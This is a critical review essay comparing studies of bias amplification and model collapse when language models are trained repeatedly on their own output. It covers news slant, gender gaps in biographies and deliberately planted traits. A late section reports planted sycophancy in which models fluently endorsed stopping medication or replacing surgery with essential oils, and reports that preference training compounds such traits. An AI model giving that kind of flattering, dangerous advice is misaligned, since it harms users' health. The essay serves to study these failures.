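The true distribution is Beta(2, 2), with a mean of 0.5. A "pretrained" model has learned Beta(3, 2), with a mean of 0.6. In round 0, the team drew 10,000 numbers from the true distribution and fitted a new curve to them. To represent the influence of pretraining, they weighted each number by the height of the pretrained curve at that point. In later rounds, both the data and the weights came from the latest fitted curve.

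The curves moved towards 0.6 and became narrower. When the team repeated the loop with equal weights, the curves stayed close to the true distribution, so the finite sample size did not cause these changes.

With large samples, one can calculate the whole sequence. A weighted fit multiplies the two curves, which adds their exponents. In round 0 this gives x³(1 − x)², or Beta(4, 3). In each later round, the fit multiplies the model's curve by itself, so the exponents double.

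| Stage | Fitted curve | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| True distribution | Beta(2, 2) | 0.500 | 0.224 |
| Round 0 | Beta(4, 3) | 0.571 | 0.175 |
| Round 1 | Beta(7, 5) | 0.583 | 0.137 |
| Round 3 | Beta(25, 17) | 0.595 | 0.075 |
| Round 10 | Beta(3073, 2049) | 0.600 | 0.007 |

Over 70% of the change in the mean happens in round 0, when the pretrained model's bias enters. After that, the loop mostly reduces variety, and by round 10 nearly every number the model generates is close to 0.60.

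The simulation therefore separates bias amplification from sampling error, one cause of collapse, but not from collapse itself, since output that shrinks to a single value has collapsed under most definitions. The weights cause both amplification and collapse, because squaring a curve favours whatever is already common, as sampling at a low temperature does. If the pretrained model had been unbiased, with a curve of Beta(2, 2), the same loop would have collapsed to 0.5 without any bias.

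### Do different neurons cause bias and decay?

The team also looked inside GPT-2 for signs that the two problems were separate. Using all 66 models, they tested whether changes in each of 9,216 neurons' weights from one round to the next were associated with changes in the share of right-leaning articles. They then repeated the test for text quality.

They found 3,243 neurons whose weights were linked to slant and 1,033 linked to quality, with 389 in both groups. They took this limited overlap to mean that different groups of neurons drive bias amplification and the loss of quality.

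The overlap between the neurons linked to slant and those linked to decay is about what chance would produce. The neurons linked to slant make up 35.2% of the total, so a random selection of 1,033 neurons would include about 364 of them, give or take 14. The actual figure is slightly higher. If bias and decay depended on separate parts of the network, the overlap should be well below 364. The result is compatible with two unrelated mechanisms, but the overlap would be similar if one of the lists consisted mostly of false positives.

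The expected number of false positives depends on the significance threshold. The main text gives a level of 5%, at which about 460 of the 9,216 neurons would pass each test by chance alone. The appendix to the 2024 preprint describes a much stricter threshold, 0.05 divided by 36,864, which almost no neurons would pass by chance, but which could miss many neurons with a real link and so understate the overlap.

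A second test used the neurons' activations (how strongly they respond to text) instead of their weights. It linked 3,062 neurons to slant and only two to quality. Wang, Wu and colleagues call this contrast "particularly strong evidence" of separate pathways. That claim is hard to accept, because a group of two neurons can't overlap much with any other group. The test largely failed to find neurons linked to quality, so it doesn't show that quality and slant depend on different neurons.

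Both tests are also correlational. Six sequences of 11 models provide at most 60 round-to-round changes, and thousands of weights change together in each. To show that particular neurons cause the slant, the team would have to alter those neurons and check whether the slant changes while quality stays the same. They suggest this as future work.

The experiment with centrist articles is better evidence that the two problems can separate, since quality held up there while the lean grew.

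### How the conclusion changed

The abstract of the 2024 preprint says that preservation and accumulation "effectively mitigate bias amplification and model collapse", and the introduction calls some of the remedies surprisingly effective. The revised preprint keeps the favourable results from the balanced articles but adds the experiment in which preservation failed. In the abstract of the version published in December 2025, Wang, Wu and colleagues instead stress that bias amplification persists even when a remedy mitigates collapse.

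Wang, Wu and colleagues make a stronger claim in a summary on the website of Holistic AI, the company where most of them worked. They write that they tried all three remedies but "none stopped the bias from growing".

The preprint's results support that statement for overfitting, but for preservation only when the real articles all came from centrist outlets. They contradict it for accumulation, where the only reported run ended 11 points below its starting level. Wang, Cai and colleagues later found no such fall when they tested accumulation on news articles with a larger model, different training data and fewer rounds.

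## Retraining and incremental fine-tuning compared under shifting user demand

The GPT-2 experiment used the same balanced prompts in every round and probably always continued training the previous round's model. Wang, Cai and colleagues changed the mix of users who supplied the prompts from round to round, and tested both replacement and accumulation with retraining and with incremental fine-tuning. Their study is therefore the most direct test of whether the effect of accumulation depends on which model each round starts from.

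### When badly served users leave

The study simulates a company that fine-tunes its model on its own customer logs. If the model serves one group of customers better than another, the well-served customers come back and the others gradually leave. The next dataset then has fewer prompts from the group the model served worse. Researchers call such a system performative because using the model changes the data it later learns from.

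Each round has four steps:

1. The developer tests the current model on equal numbers of items from an advantaged and a disadvantaged group.
2. A rule converts the two scores into the disadvantaged group's share of the next dataset.
3. The developer draws human-written prompts from the two groups in those proportions.
4. The current model answers the prompts, and the next model trains on the prompts and answers.

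A simple rule would make each group's share of the prompts proportional to its score. With scores of 0.6 and 0.4, the disadvantaged group would supply 40% of the prompts. If the scores were 0.7 and 0.3 under the next model, that share would fall to 30%.

In their experiments, Wang, Cai and colleagues replaced the rule with a fixed schedule, partly because outsiders cannot access companies' real usage data. Users therefore left at the same rate however well the model served them. In a live service, a remedy that kept the disadvantaged group satisfied would also keep that group sending prompts, so the benefit could build up over the rounds. A fixed schedule prevents this and may make every remedy look weaker than it would be in practice.

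In the news task, right-leaning articles are the advantaged group, and each round has 5,000 new examples. If the left-leaning share falls from 40% to 22% in equal steps, the training pools contain these numbers of left-leaning examples:

| Round | Share of new prompts | Replacement pool | Accumulated pool | Share of accumulated pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40% | 2,000 | 2,000 | 40% |
| 1 | 34% | 1,700 | 3,700 | 37% |
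| 2 | 28% | 1,400 | 5,100 | 34% |
| 3 | 22% | 1,100 | 6,200 | 31% |

Accumulation here keeps the original human-written answers, and it also makes the training data reflect the change in demand less strongly. The second effect would occur even if people had written every answer.

Wang, Cai and colleagues describe the starting mix inconsistently. Their main text says the first dataset had 3,000 left-leaning and 2,000 right-leaning examples, but their table of datasets lists 3,000 for the advantaged group, which is right-leaning. The table matches the 40% starting share they report for the disadvantaged group, so the main text is probably wrong.

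### Seven training settings

The team compared seven combinations of data:

| Answers | Group mix | Prompts | Earlier data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | Constant | Fresh | Discarded |
| Model | Constant | Reused | Discarded |
| Model | Constant | Fresh | Discarded |
| Human | Shifting | Fresh | Discarded |
| Model | Shifting | Fresh | Discarded |
| Human | Shifting | Fresh | Kept |
| Model | Shifting | Fresh | Kept |

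The fifth row is replacement under shifting demand, and the fourth is its real-data baseline. The last row is accumulation as defined here, and the row above it is its baseline, which uses human answers throughout.

The experiments test accumulation only with a shifting mix of users, so they can't show how well it would work if the mix stayed the same, as it does in most other studies of accumulation.

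The team cut news articles into 256-token passages and paired each prompt passage with the one that followed it. In each round, the models trained for five passes over the pool. To make new training data, the team sampled the models' answers at temperature 1.0, so each token was picked with the probability the model had learned.

The models instead chose the most probable token every time when they continued the 1,000 held-out test articles. The RoBERTa classifier that labelled these continuations left or right had an F1 score of 0.94, so the score that neutral text would receive is uncertain. If all its errors were false right-leaning labels, a balanced set of texts would score about 0.56 instead of 0.50. One of the models, Llama 3.1 8B, scored 0.559 in round 0, so it may have had no real lean then. Changes between rounds are safer to interpret than a score's distance from 0.5, provided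 the classifier makes the same kinds of errors on later text.

### Political lean under replacement

Wang, Cai and colleagues report full figures for Llama 3.1 8B without accumulation. Quality is the average score from the gibberish detector used in the GPT-2 study, where 3 means clean text.

| Measure | Starting point | Answers | Round 0 | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
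| Right-lean score | Incremental | Human | 0.559 | 0.573 | 0.598 | 0.598 |
| | Incremental | Model | 0.559 | 0.633 | 0.681 | 0.714 |
| | Retraining | Human | 0.559 | 0.564 | 0.570 | 0.609 |
| | Retraining | Model | 0.559 | 0.622 | 0.648 | 0.649 |
| Quality | Incremental | Human | 2.54 | 2.56 | 2.50 | 2.58 |
| | Incremental | Model | 2.54 | 2.28 | 2.25 | 2.25 |
| | Retraining | Human | 2.54 | 2.56 | 2.54 | 2.45 |
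| | Retraining | Model | 2.54 | 2.31 | 2.30 | 2.34 |

The right-leaning share of the training data rose by 18 points over the three rounds. With human answers, this moved the models' score by only four or five points. With model answers, the score rose by 15 points under incremental fine-tuning and nine under retraining.

Under incremental fine-tuning, about three quarters of the rise came from the synthetic answers rather than from the departing readers. The effect under retraining is harder to judge because the baseline jumped in round 3. The synthetic run was eight points above the baseline in round 2 but four points above it in round 3.

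Some of this movement is probably chance. With 1,000 test texts, two models with the same true lean could easily score four points apart. (The number of test items may be larger, since scores such as 0.5587 can't be shares of exactly 1,000 texts.) The 6.5-point gap between the two synthetic runs in round 3 is too large for that explanation, but a different random seed could also have changed the result of either run. Wang, Cai and colleagues report no repeated runs or error bars in the paper, and they don't mention repeated seeds in the instructions for their published code.

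They suggest that incremental fine-tuning amplifies bias faster because bias passes to the next model through both the new data and the weights. The figures fit this explanation. After the first round, bias rose three more points in the retrained model and eight in the incrementally fine-tuned model.

The amount of training is another possible cause. By round 3, the incrementally fine-tuned model had trained for 20 passes over 5,000 examples, compared with five for the retrained model. Extra training on human answers did not increase the lean, since the incremental baseline ended slightly below the retraining one. Extra training on synthetic answers might still increase it, but no run tested this by giving the retrained model 20 passes.

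Quality and lean also changed at different times. Under incremental fine-tuning, nearly 90% of the quality loss occurred in round 1, but about half of the rise in lean came later. A developer who watched only the quality score would have thought the loop had stabilized. This separation is easier to interpret than the one in the GPT-2 study, where the text was disintegrating while the lean grew.

Wang, Cai and colleagues also ran MMLU, a standard multiple-choice test of general knowledge. Accuracy fell from 0.582 to 0.565 with incremental fine-tuning and to 0.566 with retraining, a drop of less than 0.02 in both cases. In the text, they describe the drops as about 0.02 and 0.05, but the second number does not match their table.

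These results give little support to the argument that incremental fine-tuning preserves knowledge that retraining would lose. On this task, the retrained model kept as much general knowledge as the fine-tuned one, wrote slightly cleaner text and was less biased. The argument could still hold if a company's base model lacks specialist knowledge that the company can no longer reteach.

### Did the shift in demand matter?

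Wang, Cai and colleagues conclude that changing demand speeds up the growth of preference bias, most clearly under incremental fine-tuning. They mainly compare a loop with a shifting mix to one with a constant mix, but the shifting loop also used fresh prompts in each round, while the constant loop reused the old ones. The setting with a constant mix and fresh prompts separates the effects of the two changes.

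The paper gives figures for Llama 2 7B, an older Meta model, without naming the starting point for each round. The table shows right-lean scores for two initial mixes.

| Setting | 40% left-leaning at the start | 20% left-leaning at the start |
|---|---|---|
| Round 0, all settings | 0.580 | 0.642 |
| Round 3, constant mix, reused prompts | 0.706 | 0.670 |
| Round 3, constant mix, fresh prompts | 0.746 | 0.678 |
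| Round 3, shifting mix, fresh prompts | 0.740 | 0.693 |

With the 40% start, the departing readers made no visible difference, since the lean grew just as much when the mix stayed constant, as long as the prompts were fresh. With the 20% start, the shifting loop ended highest, but only by 1.5 points.

The team also scored the datasets that Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small model from Alibaba, generated under incremental fine-tuning. The third synthetic dataset scored 0.531 with reused prompts, 0.614 with fresh prompts and a constant mix, and 0.604 with fresh prompts and a shifting mix. The scale is unclear because the original dataset scored only 0.02, but the three setups rank in the same order as for Llama 2 with the 40% start.

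Reused prompts may slow the growth of bias because the model trained on them in round 0, together with the journalists' real continuations. If it memorized some of that text, its output for the same prompts will stay closer to the original articles. It has no memorized continuations for fresh prompts. Wang, Cai and colleagues did not test this explanation.

It is also strange that the models whose first dataset was 80% right-leaning ended with less lean than those that started at 60%. The team suggests that a model with a strong lean has less room to lean further. That could explain why the lean grew more slowly, but not why it ended up lower.

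### Political lean under accumulation

On the news task, the paper shows the effects of accumulation only as curves for Qwen2.5-1.5B and Llama 2 7B. It gives no accumulation results for Llama 3.1 8B, so the sizes of the effects can't be compared with those in the table above.

With Qwen2.5-1.5B, accumulation slowed the growth of the lean and the loss of quality. Slower growth was the only one of the four outcomes from the first section that it achieved, and the lean did not move towards 0.5.

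Wang, Cai and colleagues report that accumulating synthetic data failed to mitigate the bias in Llama 2 7B under incremental fine-tuning. Accumulating human answers did improve text quality in every round, so keeping old data had some benefit.

The real-data baseline explains why a return to neutral was unlikely. Llama 3.1 8B scored at least 0.559 in every round, even when it trained only on human-written articles. If training on those articles alone doesn't lower the score, training on a pool that is only one-quarter human-written is unlikely to.

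The failure with Llama 2 is more surprising, because incremental fine-tuning with accumulation exposes a model to the original data most often. The next table shows all the data the round 3 model in the news task was fine-tuned on, starting from the base model and counting repeats.

| Data scheme | Starting point | Examples processed | Share with human answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replacement | Retraining | 25,000 | 0% |
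| Replacement | Incremental | 100,000 | 25% |
| Accumulation | Retraining | 100,000 | 25% |
| Accumulation | Incremental | 250,000 | 40% |

By round 3, the Llama 2 model had gone through the original dataset 20 times, and 40% of its training examples had human answers. If frequent exposure to real data were enough to control the lean, this design should have worked best. But the model had also processed 150,000 examples with synthetic answers, twice as many as under replacement. Either could have determined the result, and one run isn't enough to separate their effects.

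In the two middle rows, incremental fine-tuning under replacement and retraining under accumulation both give the model five passes over the original dataset and five over each of three synthetic ones. Retraining mixes the four datasets, whereas incremental fine-tuning goes through them in order and finishes with the newest and most skewed.

Comparing these two designs would therefore show how much of accumulation's benefit comes from mixing old data with new, rather than from having trained on the old data at some point. The comparison would be imperfect because different models would have written the synthetic answers. Wang, Cai and colleagues discuss each starting point separately but don't compare the two.

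### Creative and factual preferences

Accumulation did much better on the second task, which measured whether models came to prefer factual, non-creative answers. The advantaged group was Dolly, a set of about 15,000 instructions and answers written by employees of the software company Databricks. The disadvantaged group was a set of about 6,650 creative-writing prompts with answers from ChatGPT, so, as with TinyStories, some of the "real" data came from a model outside the loop.

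The loop ran for five rounds of 2,000 examples each, and the creative share fell from 20% to zero. The change was more extreme than in the news task because, under replacement, the last model received no creative examples in its final round. If the share fell in equal steps, the accumulated pool still contained 1,000 creative examples, or 10%.

The team scored the models with Preference Dissection, a benchmark that breaks a model's preferences into separate attributes across ten scenarios. They averaged the probability that the model preferred the non-creative attribute.

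Bias grew faster under both starting points when demand shifted. Accumulation reduced this growth and brought the result close to that of the real-data setting. This was the only task on which accumulation beat the filtering method that Wang, Cai and colleagues designed to reduce bias.

They also found that the loop with a constant mix and reused prompts followed much the same path as accumulation. That loop discarded all its old data but kept 400 creative prompts in every round. Accumulation may therefore have worked here mainly by keeping creative examples in the data, not by keeping human answers.

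This explanation is incomplete. The creative prompts also disappeared in the baseline with shifting demand. If that is the real-data setting the team means, human answers kept the bias low even without creative examples.

The size of the bias is also hard to judge. All the raw scores lay between 0.4 and 0.6, where 0.5 is neutral, and the team rescaled them with min-max normalization, which sets the lowest score to 0 and the highest to 1. If the raw scores ran from 0.48 to 0.52, for example, a change of 0.01 would fill a quarter of the chart. Neutral would stay at 0.5 only if the raw range were centered on 0.5.

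Stretching the scale does not undermine the main finding, because curves that look close on the stretched scale are even closer on the raw one. But it may exaggerate how much bias there was to prevent.

### Mathematics and the shrinking gap

The third task was the mathematics test, where disparate bias is the gap in accuracy between easy school problems and hard olympiad ones. Wang, Cai and colleagues took both kinds from NuminaMath, a collection of 860,000 problems with solutions. The easy problems were the advantaged group, on the assumption that users ask them more often. Hard problems fell from 40% to 20% of the prompts over five rounds. (The example commands in the team's code run this task for three rounds.)

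They trained the 1.5-billion and 7-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5-Math and tested each on 500 easy and 500 hard problems. They counted how many problems each model solved on the first attempt and measured how closely its answers matched the reference solutions in wording and meaning. The similarity score is a weaker measure of ability, since a correct solution that uses a different method can score poorly.

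The gap between easy and hard problems narrowed over the rounds, so bias fell by the usual measure, but overall accuracy also fell. The models were training on their own solutions, including the wrong ones. Developers often filter out bad solutions before training, so the damage may be greater here than in practice.

Accumulation slowed both declines. The models kept more of their ability, and the gap between the groups stayed wider. A developer who tracked only the gap would conclude that accumulation made the model less fair, even if users with hard problems were better off.

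A ratio is less misleading in such cases. If both accuracies fall by the same proportion, the gap in percentage points shrinks by that proportion too, but the ratio doesn't change. In the invented example in the first section, the model remained exactly twice as accurate on easy problems as on hard ones. Comparing each group's accuracy with its own level in round 0 would be better still, because it shows how much accuracy each group has lost.

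The shift towards easy problems slowed both the loss of accuracy and the narrowing of the gap for the smaller model, but the larger model's accuracy declined faster than in the loop with a constant mix. Wang, Cai and colleagues suggest that larger models are more sensitive to changes in their training data. That is possible, but they tested only two models from one family and did not repeat the runs, which is too little evidence to show an effect of size.

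### Why the GPT-2 result looked better

The GPT-2 paper reported that accumulation brought bias towards neutral, but Wang, Cai and colleagues write that they did not see this effect. The two experiments cover the same topic and use the same detector for bad text, but differ in almost everything else.

| | GPT-2 study | Study with shifting demand (news task) |
|---|---|---|
| Models | GPT-2 | Qwen2.5-1.5B, Llama 2 7B, Llama 3.1 8B |
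| Real data | 1,518 articles, a third each left, centre and right | 5,000 examples, 40% left and 60% right |
| Training prompts | Same articles every round | Fresh passages, increasingly right-leaning |
| Length of each continuation | 64 tokens | 256 tokens |
| Decoding for training data | Most probable token | Random sampling at temperature 1.0 |
| Decoding for the test | Most probable token | Most probable token |
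| Test prompts | The training articles | 1,000 held-out articles |
| Classifier | Three labels, F1 0.92 | Two labels, F1 0.94 |
| Neutral level | 33.3% | 50% |
| Rounds | 10 | 3 |
| Starting point | Probably incremental | Incremental and retraining |
| Result of accumulation | Right-leaning share fell from 53.7% to 42.7% | Lean rose more slowly (Qwen), no mitigation under incremental fine-tuning (Llama 2) |

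The studies conflict partly because their scales differ. A score of 42.7% would mean a slight lean to the left on a two-way test, but it is still too far right on the three-way test. Neither study found that accumulation made a model neutral.

The political balance of the real data could explain most of the remaining difference between the two studies. In the GPT-2 study, mixing in balanced articles moved the output towards neutral. In the newer study, the original examples already leaned right, and each round added prompts that leaned further right.

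The choice of test prompts may also have made the GPT-2 result look better than it was. Wang, Wu and colleagues measured slant in continuations of the same articles they used for training. If each round did start from the previous round's model, the accumulated model may have memorized some of the real continuations, which were balanced, and repeated them. Its measured slant would then fall even if it wrote about new topics with the same slant as before.

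Memory is unlikely to fully explain the scores. The model made far fewer passes over each article under preservation than under accumulation, but ended with almost the same score. If memory were the main cause, accumulation should have scored much higher. A test on held-out articles would show how much memory contributed.

The difference in decoding probably doesn't explain the conflict. The GPT-2 loop always chose the most probable token, which tends to exaggerate bias, so it should have been harder to control than the newer loop, where the models sampled at random. Yet accumulation looked more effective in the GPT-2 loop.

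The number of rounds might matter. Without a remedy, GPT-2's slant peaked in round 6 and then fell, which a three-round experiment would have missed. The slant of Qwen or Llama under accumulation could also level off or fall later. The first three rounds show no sign of this, but they are too few to rule it out.

The experiments also don't show how much the results depend on the model. Larger models may begin with a different political lean or respond differently to the same articles. Unlike the GPT-2 study, the newer paper has no scores for its models before fine-tuning, so it isn't clear how much of their lean in round 0 came from pretraining.

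The simplest missing experiment would run the newer loop with balanced articles, a constant mix and accumulation. If the lean then fell towards 0.5, the balance of the data would probably explain the conflict. A run with left-leaning articles as the advantaged group instead would also help. If the output still drifted right, the cause would be the models or the classifier rather than the data.

Both studies also lack controls for repeated exposure and extra training. One control would continue training on the original articles alone, for as many passes as they get under accumulation. Another would give a model trained under replacement as many training steps as the accumulated model receives, which in round 3 is four times the usual number. Gerstgrasser and colleagues ran something close to the second control, using size-matched pools, but they measured test loss, not bias. None of these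 runs would need a large laboratory, since Wang, Cai and colleagues report that two 80 GB A100 graphics processors were enough for all their experiments.

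## Gender bias and seeded traits when old data are discarded

Wang, Cai and colleagues varied the starting weights, but the mix of users was usually shifting too, so the effect of the weights alone is hard to see. Two other studies from 2026 compared starting points without that complication, and both discarded the old synthetic data in every round. Proskurina and colleagues tracked a gender bias already present in real biographies, and *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent* tracked traits that the researchers had planted.

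### Biographies and the equal-opportunity gap

Proskurina and colleagues used short professional biographies from the Bias in Bios dataset, which labels each one with a profession and a gender. They kept 27,752 biographies, about 990 for each of 28 professions, so that common professions would not dominate. They did not balance the genders. In the test data, about 91% of the nurses are women and 85% of the surgeons are men.

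In round 0, they trained Qwen2.5-0.5B, a half-billion-parameter model, on these biographies. Five rounds of training on synthetic biographies followed. They generated the synthetic text in two ways. In seeded generation, the model received the opening words of a real biography and wrote the rest. In few-shot generation, it received three real biographies and wrote a new one for a named profession.

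Each seeded biography begins with human-written text, so some human writing remains in every round. This text makes up about 8% of an average biography when the opening is five tokens long, and 62% when it is 50 tokens. The opening also often determines the person's gender ("She received her BS degree"). The few-shot prompt names only the profession, so either gender can appear in the model's output.

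To test for bias, the team showed each model a biography with two professions, the correct one and a fixed alternative, and checked which the model considered more probable. The equal-opportunity gap for a profession is

g = (share of men classified correctly) − (share of women classified correctly).

The team combined the 28 gaps into a single score by taking the root mean square:

√[(g₁² + g₂² + … + g₂₈²) / 28].

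Squaring the gaps prevents one in favour of men from cancelling one in favour of women, and gives large gaps more weight. Two professions with gaps of 10 and −10 points get a score of 10, while two with gaps of 0 and 20 get about 14.

The fixed alternative to "attorney" was "paralegal", and the fixed alternative to "nurse" was "physician". After five rounds of incremental fine-tuning on seeded text, the model mistook female attorneys for paralegals 49 percentage points more often than male attorneys, up from 21 points in round 0. It mistook male nurses for physicians 43 points more often than female nurses, up from 9 points.

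### Restarting did not reliably help

The table shows the combined gap, in percentage points, for each design. The last row is a real-data baseline, in which the team kept training on the same human biographies.

| Training text | Starting point | Round 0 | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seeded | Incremental | 13.18 | 15.84 | 15.37 | 15.90 | 20.37 | 19.38 |
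| Seeded | Retraining | 13.18 | 17.51 | 17.40 | 14.15 | 18.34 | 17.92 |
| Few-shot | Incremental | 13.18 | 16.36 | 18.82 | 15.64 | 13.93 | 13.45 |
| Few-shot | Retraining | 13.18 | 16.39 | 16.44 | 18.15 | 19.66 | 18.90 |
| Human | Incremental | 13.18 | 12.57 | 11.31 | 12.44 | 12.57 | – |

Synthetic text clearly widened the gap. All 20 scores for models trained on it are above 13.18, the highest score on human text.

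The effect of the starting point is much less clear. Proskurina and colleagues conclude that incremental fine-tuning amplifies bias more strongly and more steadily than retraining. The seeded runs partly support this, since the gap peaked at 20.37 with incremental fine-tuning and 18.34 with retraining. But the average gaps over the five synthetic rounds were nearly the same, at 17.4 and 17.1. With few-shot text, the ranking reversed, as the incremental run ended almost where it began and the retrained model finished more than five points worse.

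That apparent recovery is partly an effect of averaging. Between rounds 2 and 5 of the incremental few-shot run, the gap for attorneys fell from 44 points to almost zero and the gap for professors from 31 to 4. But the gap against male nurses was 29 points, up from 9 in round 0, and the gap for personal trainers had grown from 5 points to 32. A gap can also close because a model gives everyone the same answer. For example, a model that always chose "attorney" over "paralegal" would classify every attorney correctly and every paralegal wrongly, so both gaps would be zero.

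A few professions dominate the score, with attorneys, nurses and pastors accounting for 57% of the summed squared gaps in the last round of the incremental seeded run. Individual gaps also vary widely between rounds. In the same run, the gap for physicians went from 5 points to 44 and then to 12 in consecutive rounds, which helped to produce the peak in round 4. With swings that large and no error bars, a two-point difference between peaks is weak evidence about starting weights.

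### Which checkpoint did the restarts use?

The paper describes the starting checkpoint for the retraining runs in two ways. In one, each round restarted from the round 0 model, so every later model had trained on the human biographies and then on one synthetic set. In the other, each round restarted from the original Qwen model, so every later model had trained on only one synthetic set.

The published results suggest that the two retraining runs used different checkpoints. For each of 28 professions, Proskurina and colleagues report the difference between the probabilities the model assigns to women's and men's biographies. In round 1 with few-shot text, these differences are identical to four decimal places for retraining and incremental fine-tuning in every profession, as would happen if both runs trained the round 0 model on the same batch of text.

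With seeded text, the figures do not match. The retraining figures stay close to their round 0 values throughout, as they would if every model had been trained only once from the original Qwen. Scores on MMLU, a general-knowledge test, are consistent with this. The retrained seeded model scored 42.16% in round 1, close to the 42.14% measured after one session on human biographies. A second session on human biographies lowered the score to 40.31%.

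If this inference is right, the seeded comparison varies both the training method and the human data the models saw. The incremental models had trained on the complete human biographies in round 0, whereas the retrained ones had seen only the openings. The few-shot comparison, the one in which retraining did worse, is less confounded.

### Does fairness fail before quality?

Proskurina and colleagues propose the widening gender gap as an early warning of model collapse. MMLU complicates this claim, since it fell early too.

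| MMLU accuracy (%) | Round 0 | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seeded, retraining | 42.14 | 42.16 | 40.26 | 39.94 | 39.27 | 39.14 |
| Few-shot, retraining | 42.14 | 41.49 | 40.68 | 39.83 | 39.42 | 37.31 |
| Human, incremental | 42.14 | 40.31 | 38.19 | 36.29 | 34.57 | – |

The seeded retraining run fits the claim best. In round 1, its gender gap grew by over four points while its MMLU score stayed the same. By round 2, the MMLU score had fallen nearly two points, out of an eventual three, so the wider gap gave at most one round of warning. The original Qwen model had scored 44.38% on MMLU, so accuracy had started to fall before any synthetic text was added.

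The MMLU score fell most with incremental fine-tuning on seeded text, from 42.14% to 32.08%. It is hard to call quality stable here, because the model lost more than half of its advantage over guessing, which scores 25% on MMLU's four-option questions.

But most of the loss probably had little to do with synthetic data. *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training* (2026) warns that comparing a later round with round 0 mixes the effect of synthetic data with that of continued training itself, and uses a matched run on real text to separate them. The human baseline here serves the same purpose, although it repeats the same biographies and a stricter control would use fresh ones. The baseline lost about 1.9 points per session. A fifth session at that rate would have brought it to roughly 32.7%, close to the synthetic result.

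The gender gap did not grow in the same baseline, where the model kept training on human biographies. This better supports the conclusion that the synthetic text affected the gap, and that the loss of general knowledge in the incremental runs came mainly from repeatedly training a small model on biographies.

Perplexity is a less informative supporting measure. It fell from 16.07 to 10.55 in the incremental seeded run, but the team calculated it on whatever text the model was training on at the time. It also fell on human text, to 12.01, so it can't show whether quality declined.

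The other measure is the difference in probability between women's and men's biographies. Averaged over professions, it moved from −0.093 to −0.106 over five rounds of incremental few-shot training. When the model was trained on human text instead, it reached −0.103 after four further rounds. Continued training therefore explains the apparent increase in bias about as well as synthetic data does.

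The team also ran two outside tests of stereotyping. On one, SoFA, the bias score doubled from 0.51 to 1.02 in the incremental seeded run, while in the seeded retraining run it peaked at 0.76 in round 3 and ended at 0.66. This is the best evidence in the study that continuing from old weights makes bias worse. However, the reported human baseline doesn't include SoFA, so continued training could be responsible for part of this rise too.

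### Planting a trait and copying it

An operation is idempotent if repeating it has no further effect. *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent* uses the word to mean that once a model has picked up a trait, the trait mostly stays the same or fades over further rounds of training on the model's output.

The researchers planted each trait by fine-tuning a model on a small set of examples. The traits included hopelessness, sycophancy (flattering agreement with the user), a belief in luck, a mystical style they called "bliss", reckless financial advice and pessimism about Nvidia shares. A model with a planted trait then answered open-ended questions that did not hint at the trait, and the next model trained on those answers.

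OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini gave each new model's answers to 12 test questions two scores from 1 to 100, one for the trait and one for coherence. It scored more than 1,000 models of up to 70 billion parameters.

They adjusted the number of examples used to plant the trait so that the first model's trait score just passed 5, 20, 40, 60 or 80. The score rose very steeply with the number of examples. For hopelessness, 14 examples were enough to pass 5, 16 to pass 40, and 18 to pass 80.

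They tried three training methods:

- **Supervised fine-tuning**, in which a chat model learns to imitate the previous model's answers.
- **Synthetic document fine-tuning**, in which a base model, or one treated as such, trains on documents that the previous model wrote.
- **Direct preference optimization (DPO)**, in which the model learns to favour one answer over another. The preferred answers came from the latest model and the rejected ones from the original model, which lacked the trait.

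With the first two methods, traits grew in only 12 of 270 document runs, or about 4%. In supervised fine-tuning of Qwen3-4B, hopelessness scores rose from almost zero to between 83 and 99 for a few sizes of planting set, but fell back to the baseline for neighbouring sizes.

### What happened with new random seeds

The researchers then reran supervised cases in which a trait had grown. In one set of reruns, they kept the model with the planted trait and changed only the random seeds for the later rounds. In the other, they also replanted the trait from scratch. They counted a trait as growing if its score rose at least 15 points above the starting level in round 4 or later.

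| Trait | Same planted model | Trait planted again |
|---|---|---|
| Hopelessness, retraining | 20 of 30 | 0 of 30 |
| Hopelessness, incremental | 16 of 30 | 0 of 30 |
| Sycophancy | 5 of 40 | 0 of 40 |
| Bliss | 2 of 40 | 1 of 40 |
| Luck | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Nvidia pessimism | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Total | 43 of 170 | 1 of 170 |

Growth usually disappeared, as the researchers say, but hopelessness was a large exception. It grew again in most reruns and accounted for 36 of the 43 repeats in the first column. Without it, the repeat rate was 7 in 110.

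The single success in 170 in the last column also makes growth look more fragile than it is. The response to planting examples is so steep that a new random seed often left the first model without the trait, so there was nothing to amplify. Those runs therefore partly test whether planting works reliably, not only whether the loop amplifies a planted trait.

The two rows for hopelessness directly compare starting points: growth recurred in 20 of 30 runs with retraining and 16 of 30 with incremental fine-tuning, a difference that chance could easily produce. Training a single model repeatedly on its own documents, with no restarts, didn't cause growth. The choice of starting weights therefore made little visible difference when models only imitated earlier output.

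When a seeded trait grew stronger, it usually ruined the text. Models seeded with hopelessness ended up repeating apologies or single tokens, which anyone reading the output would notice. Sycophancy was more troubling because the models, despite falling back on stock praise, still wrote fluent answers that endorsed plans such as stopping medication or replacing surgery with essential oils.

### Preference training compounds

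By contrast, when DPO training continued from the previous model in each round, bliss and the belief in luck grew strongly, misanthropy grew moderately, and reckless advice hardly grew at all. The belief in luck grew across a wide range of settings. Answers got shorter but often stayed fairly coherent. The models usually had more plausible ways to continue a sentence, so the change was not the familiar loss of variety.

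The growth disappeared when each round restarted from the original model, even with 600 preference pairs per round, several times the number in the main runs.

The difference comes from what each method trains the model to do. Imitation trains it to copy a target, and the trait is usually a little weaker in the copy than in the original. Preference training moves the model away from trait-free answers and towards its own. If, for example, each round of preference training added five points to the trait score, ten rounds on the same weights would add 50, while a model restarted each round would gain only five.

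This makes preference training the clearest case where the starting weights matter. It also resembles how companies keep updating a model on user ratings, and users may well prefer agreeable answers.

### Pretrained and planted bias

The two studies seem to disagree. Synthetic text widened the gender gap in every run by Proskurina and colleagues, while planted traits seldom grew through imitation. Scale may explain some of the difference, since a round of biographies contained 27,752 texts and most rounds in the trait experiments used a few dozen to a few hundred.

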